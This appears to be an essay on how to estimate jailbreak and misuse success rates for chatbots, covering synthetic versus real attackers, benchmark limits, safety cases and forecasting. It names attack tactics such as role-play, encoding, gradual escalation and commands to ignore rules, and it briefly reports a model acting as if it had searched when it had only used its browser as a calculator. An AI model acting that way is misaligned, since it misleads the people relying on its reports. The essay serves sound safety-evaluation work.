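People who misuse chatbots can also automate their attempts. This changes the target population, especially if the developer counts attempts instead of people. Suppose 2% of people use a program that makes 200 attempts each, and everyone else makes three attempts by hand. Those programs then make 58% of all attempts.

*JailbreaksOverTime* excluded attacks that programs find by optimization, arguing that they were rarer, were costly and required expertise. That was reasonable for data from 2023, but coding agents can now write and run many such programs for people without the expertise. On two unfamiliar automated methods, the paper's retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers.

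A second detector did better, catching 51% and 79%. It replaces the payload in a suspicious prompt with ten known harmful requests and checks whether the tactic still works. This takes too much computation to run on every message, but it can find tactics that don't resemble anything in the reference set.

If real misusers make more use of AI, a synthetic set of attacks could look more realistic without having improved. Their wording will become more like that of the developer's attacker if both rely on similar models. The developer should therefore separate real attempts made by hand from automated ones and compare its attacker with each group. It can then recalculate the overall success rate for several plausible shares of automated attempts, since the true share is hard to observe and may change quickly.

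### A refresh schedule

A developer should not wait for a new model before updating its attacks. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of bad behaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. For a product with its own logs, a reasonable starting schedule would be:

| When | What to do |
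|---|---|
| Every week | Code a random sample of about 200 new attempts, update the real shares and reweight the results |
| Every month | Estimate the missing mass again and seed the attacker with newly confirmed tactics |
| Before each change to the model or safeguards | Rerun the attacks and check the detectors' thresholds |
| Every six months | Collect new human red-team records, test predictive validity again, and retrain the attacker if it fails |

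The thresholds need checking even if the detector stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) considers a detector that reads a model's internal activations and keeps its old threshold after the model changes. The developer can run its stored harmless prompts through the new model and compare the scores without collecting new labels.

Some events should prompt an earlier refresh:

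- **A new cluster of attempts.** Sangfor's system sends a cluster of unfamiliar conversations to staff once it has at least 30 members. They decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use or noise. This check also makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data on purpose.
- **A large change in weights.** If the effective sample size falls below a limit set in advance, the developer should write more attempts using the underrepresented tactics.
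- **A failed forecast.** If the real success rate falls outside the predicted range, the developer should check whether the mix of tactics has changed or whether real attempts now succeed more often within each tactic.
- **A new group of users or a new feature.** Adding a language, file uploads or access to outside tools can introduce tactics that old logs could not contain.

Frequent checks will produce false alarms. Testing five tactics every week at the usual 5% level means 260 tests a year, and about 13 of them will show a change by chance. Requiring the same tactic to show a change two weeks in a row reduces false alarms to less than one a year, but delays detection by a week. For severe harms, a single credible new attack should be enough to start a review.

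Each refresh also makes results harder to compare over time. If the success rate falls from 3% to 2% after the developer has changed both the safeguards and the attacks, either change could be responsible. The developer should keep the old attack set unchanged and run both sets on the new system. The old set shows whether the system resists the same attacks better than before, and the new one gives the current estimate of the success rate.

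## What a mismatch does to a safety claim

Even a recently updated attacker will differ from real users, and a developer who publishes a success rate needs to know how much those differences could change it. The synthetic attempts can have the wrong mix of tactics, be more or less skilful than people's attempts with the same tactic, or omit some tactics altogether. These errors differ in size and have different remedies, so the developer should estimate each one separately.

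### Splitting the error into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, made a similar split for prediction models. In one example, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether someone had a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have had more of the people the model already misclassified often, similar people might have had different chances of employment in the two states, or Maryland might have had groups that were rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting the West Virginia data can help in the first case, but the other two usually call for new data from Maryland.

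For attacks, the same reasoning gives

real rate − synthetic rate = Σ [p(t) − q(t)] · s(t) + Σ p(t) · [r(t) − s(t)] + p₀ · r₀

Here p(t) and q(t) are the shares of real and synthetic attempts that use tactic t, and r(t) and s(t) are the success rates of those attempts. Both sums run over the tactics the developer tested. Untested tactics make up a combined share p₀ of real attempts and have a success rate of r₀.

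In the five-tactic example, the attacker had a raw success rate of 3.55% and never used the "other" tactics that make up 5% of real attempts.

| Part of the error | Term | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mix of tactics | Σ [p(t) − q(t)] · s(t) | −0.15 points |
| Wrong skill within a tactic | Σ p(t) · [r(t) − s(t)] | +3 points, if people succeed at gradual escalation 30% of the time instead of 10% |
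| Untested tactics | p₀ · r₀ | 0 to +5 points |

Reweighting corrects the mix, but the real rate could still be anywhere from 3.4% to 8.4% because of the untested 5% alone. If people are also better at escalation than the attacker, the range becomes 6.4% to 11.4%, well above the raw rate of 3.55%.

These ranges can be enough for a decision. If the developer has promised a success rate below 5%, and synthetic attempts succeed as often as real ones, the promise holds as long as the untested tactics succeed less than 32% of the time. That is over three times the success rate of escalation, the attacker's best tactic, so the developer might reasonably accept the risk. But if people succeed at escalation 30% of the time, the developer has broken the promise even if the untested tactics never succeed.

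The untested share matters more as safeguards improve. If the developer cut the success rate of every tested tactic by 90%, the range would run from 0.34% to 5.34%. The lower end would also fall by 90%, but the upper end by only about 36%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% therefore has to test nearly everything people try.

Williams and colleagues directly measured some parts of the error in their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour. The forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They ran the new model in their simulator on prompts from its own deployment. Because the model and prompts matched the real deployment, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this result with the simulator's result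 on the older prompts to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Similarly, an attack tester can isolate differences in skill by running real and synthetic attempts that use the same tactic against the same system.

### Looking safer or less safe than it is

The mismatch in the escalation example makes a system look safer than it is, but a mismatch can also make a system look less safe. If the attacker writes better role-play than people do, the real rate is lower than the reweighted rate. Selecting attacks for success can have a much larger effect, and it probably explains much of the gap between synthetic and human prompts in Anthropic's tests from early 2025.

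One mismatch can even make a model look too dangerous and its new safeguard look too good. Imagine that encoded attempts succeeded 40% of the time before the developer added a classifier and 2% afterwards, while the other tactics' success rates stayed the same. Encoding makes up 45% of the synthetic set but only 5% of real attempts:

| | Before the classifier | After the classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
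| Synthetic set | 20.65% | 3.55% | 83% |
| Real attempts, tested tactics only | 5.3% | 3.4% | 36% |

The developer could truthfully report that the classifier stopped 83% of the attacks that used to succeed in its test, but it stopped about a third of the real users' attacks that used to succeed. With the classifier in place, attacks succeed at almost the same rate in the test and among real users, so checking only the current success rate would not reveal the problem.

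### What zero successes can support

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A thousand failures therefore support a claim that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

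Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the limit to the patients in the trial and notes that researchers can also calculate it for subgroups, such as an age group. A trial with 3,000 adults and no children gives a limit of 0.1% for adults but can't provide one for children.

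The subgroups in an attack test are tactics. Suppose the attacker in the five-tactic example makes 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. The limit is 0.1% for attempts with the attacker's own mix of tactics. But only 150 of the attempts were direct requests, so the limit for direct requests is 2%. Direct requests make up 40% of real attempts, so they could add 0.8 percentage points to the real success rate. In general, the limit for the tested tactics together is 3/n times the largest weight, which is eight here, so the limit is 0.8%. The untested 5% of real attempts could all succeed, which raises the limit for all real attempts to 5.8%, or 58 times what the simple formula gives.

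By comparison, if 300 real attempts drawn at random from different people all failed, the limit would be 1%. Those attempts would support a much stronger claim about real use than 3,000 synthetic ones, because a random sample includes tactics roughly in proportion to their use, even tactics that nobody has named.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. In attack tests, that thoroughness depends on the judge. If a judge detects only 83.6% of unsafe answers and flags none in n attempts, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers is about 3.6/n instead of 3/n.

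The formula also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. A developer who patches the system and restarts the count after each successful attack gets many chances to see a long run of failures by luck. If the patches do nothing and the true success rate stays at one in 1,000, each count has a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 failed attacks in a row, which is enough to claim a lower rate. Over ten counts, the chance of at least one such run is about 40%.

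In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on records of people using coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of further sessions would reveal a new kind.

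Their method can also handle test cases that differ from real use. It multiplies each new failure by the ratio of that case's frequency in real use to its frequency in the test. The tester has to know this ratio, and it must never exceed a fixed maximum. If the attacker never uses a tactic that people do use, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Li and colleagues suggest drawing a fixed share of the test cases from real use. If real attempts make up a tenth of the test, the ratio can't exceed ten for any tactic. This takes little effort for a developer that has records of real attempts, though it can't cover tactics that people adopt later.

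### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons published in October 2026 is a careful test, but its overall score provides little evidence about deployment. The rise in unsafe answers, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, is an average over eight systems and eleven attacks.

Maple and colleagues chose the requests from about 12,000 public prompts. They kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, then favoured the ones that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked the final 24 for each kind of harm, preferring short, direct requests that would fit easily into different jailbreaks. This selection makes sense because a jailbreak needs some refusals to overcome. But requiring unsafe answers raises the rate for plain requests and favouring safe ones lowers it, so nobody can tell from the benchmark whether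 11.08% is higher or lower than the rate for plain requests from real users.

The figure for jailbreaks depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Role-play and templates got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, small changes of wording and commands to ignore the rules each worked between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues had also tried several settings of each attack on three models and kept the most successful ones. People who copy a jailbreak from a forum may use less successful settings. The benchmark also doesn't test attacks that spread a request over many turns.

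The choice of systems matters just as much. The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average increase of about 21 percentage points. The average over all eight was 7.57 points, so the five larger systems must have averaged about −0.5. Almost all of the overall increase therefore comes from the three small systems, and a company that deploys a large one learns very little from that average.

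The judge's errors also make the score uncertain. On 859 answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At these rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's answers, many of which may have been plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the score, because the usual correction would give a negative number of unsafe answers.

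Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons instead. Some of these comparisons are informative because they use the same requests with and without a jailbreak. For violent crime, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.56% to 16.67%. This is decent evidence that a system's refusal of plain requests is a poor guide to how it handles known jailbreaks. Part of the rise could be false alarms, since answers in code or in story form are harder to judge.

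A company can't learn from the benchmark what share of misuse attempts would succeed against its product. It would need to know its users' real mix of tactics and its own system's result for each tactic. MLCommons withholds individual systems' results by type of attack, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error, so outsiders can't reweight those results to match real use.

### Turning red-team effort into estimated risk

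A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

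Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need to make along the way. Red teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long this takes, adding time for the accounts that they would have lost to bans. The developer then adds the red team's evasion time to the time a novice would need with an unguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The function p_pre gives the chance of causing harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives the same chance with them. In this model, safeguards prevent harm by making misuse take longer, so more people give up before succeeding. To estimate the annual risk, the developer averages p_post over the lengths of time people are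 willing to persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage a successful attempt causes.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can get five a day from an unguarded assistant, which takes 20 days. The red team takes 60 days to get past the safeguards, so a novice would need 80 days in total. If 40% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the developer would estimate that the safeguards prevent seven out of eight successes. But if real misusers can get past the safeguards in ten days, they need only 30 days in total. If 30% would persist that long, there will be six times as many successes as the developer estimated.

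A mismatch can undermine two claims in the argument. The first is that the requests represent what real users would ask for. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for this. The second is that red teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novices, which is plausible for hired experts but much harder to defend for an automated adversary. A program can make thousands of attempts in a day without using a tactic that novices use routinely, and an hour of its running time has no obvious equivalent in human hours.

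Clymer and colleagues address the problem of skill by making deliberately cautious choices. Their red teamers can attempt the easiest requests first, learn how well each answer scored, and use any resource that a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. They recommend including requests in the same proportions that a malicious user would need at each stage. If there are too many routes to harm to list, they suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get past the safeguards.

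They also expect the estimate to go out of date, so the developer keeps testing after release, partly through a bounty, and has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. That figure comes from example settings, and they describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

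This addresses the problem of skill well, because a red team that is too strong makes the system look less safe than it is. It works less well for untested requests, because even an excellent red team won't measure how easily people can get an answer to a request nobody thought to list. The one-month deadline helps only if the developer notices the new kind of misuse, which is doubtful when each request looks ordinary. Clymer and colleagues also say the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

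### Extrapolating from test queries to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment. They score each test query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. They write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. When n is large, it roughly follows

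ln(−ln Q(n)) = c − d · ln n

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten highest-scoring test queries. This means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q(n) are 13.8 and 9.2, which differ by a factor of 1.5. Dividing 9.2 by 1.5 gives 6.1 for one query in 10,000, or a probability of about 0.2%. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 4.1 for one query in 100,000, or about 1.7%. The developer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful answer about one time in 60, although no test query did so more than about one time in 10,000.

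Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability that the model gives any useful answer.

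The forecast depends on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by splitting a single pool of queries into a test set and a simulated deployment. With real users, a very small mismatch could ruin the forecast. If one real attempt in 1,000 uses an untested tactic that works half the time, the average success rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. But about 100 of 100,000 attempts will use that tactic, so the worst elicitation probability will be around 50% instead of 1.7%. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions could be as low as 0.001, which is far too small for most comparisons to detect.

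Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only changes in the number of queries and that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They hope past queries will often resemble future ones, and suggest taking test queries from earlier use or a small beta test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* likewise describes the method as needing access to the distribution of inputs after deployment.

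A beta test is unlikely to provide that distribution for misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 is a misuse attempt, a beta test with 50,000 conversations will contain about five. Jones and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that the developer keep updating the forecast with real traffic after release and use it to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The test queries then come from the right population, although the developer gets them only after people have begun using the model. The forecast can still miss tactics that first appear after the traffic was collected.

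### Rewriting a safety claim

Suppose the developer in the five-tactic example sees the attacker's raw success rate of 3.55% and announces, "Our safeguards block over 96% of misuse attempts." Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which concern only the attempts in a test, from inferential claims, which extend the result to a wider population. The announcement is inferential because it covers misuse attempts outside the test, and the test alone doesn't support it. The developer could truthfully make the descriptive claim that its safeguards blocked over 96% of the attacks in the test.

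| What the announcement leaves out | Evidence that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Whose attempts it covers | Records from the product's own users, with a list of exclusions |
| When it applies | The dates of the records and the version of the system |
| How far the attacker differs from users | Tactic shares for both, with a real-to-real baseline |
| Whether people succeed as often as the attacker | Real attempts against the same version |
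| What nobody tested | The estimated share of attempts that use untested tactics |

With that evidence, the developer could write:

> We estimate that between 6.4% and 11.4% of misuse attempts in our consumer chat app would obtain forbidden help from version 4. This estimate uses 2,000 attempts we identified between July and September 2026. It excludes business customers and any misuse we failed to detect. Our automated attacker's mix of tactics differed from our users' by a total variation distance of 0.45, compared with 0.04 between two samples of users, so we reweighted its results to match. People succeeded at gradual escalation 30% of the time and the attacker 10%, so we used the 30% figure. On the other tactics we tested, their success rates were similar. About 5% of attempts use tactics we did not test, and for the upper figure we assumed all of these succeed. Sampling error could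 move either figure by up to 1.5 points. We will replace this estimate by March 2027, or sooner if we change the safeguards.

The share of attempts blocked has fallen from over 96% to between 88.6% and 93.6%, and a reader can now see why. This wording suits a claim about how often misuse succeeds. To claim that the safeguards can withstand a determined attacker, the developer should instead state the attacker's skill, access, budget and search time.

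The rewritten claim also helps the developer decide what to test next, because the whole five-point range comes from the untested tactics. If the developer ran a few hundred real attempts using those tactics and 10% succeeded, the range would narrow to a single estimate of about 6.9%, apart from sampling error.
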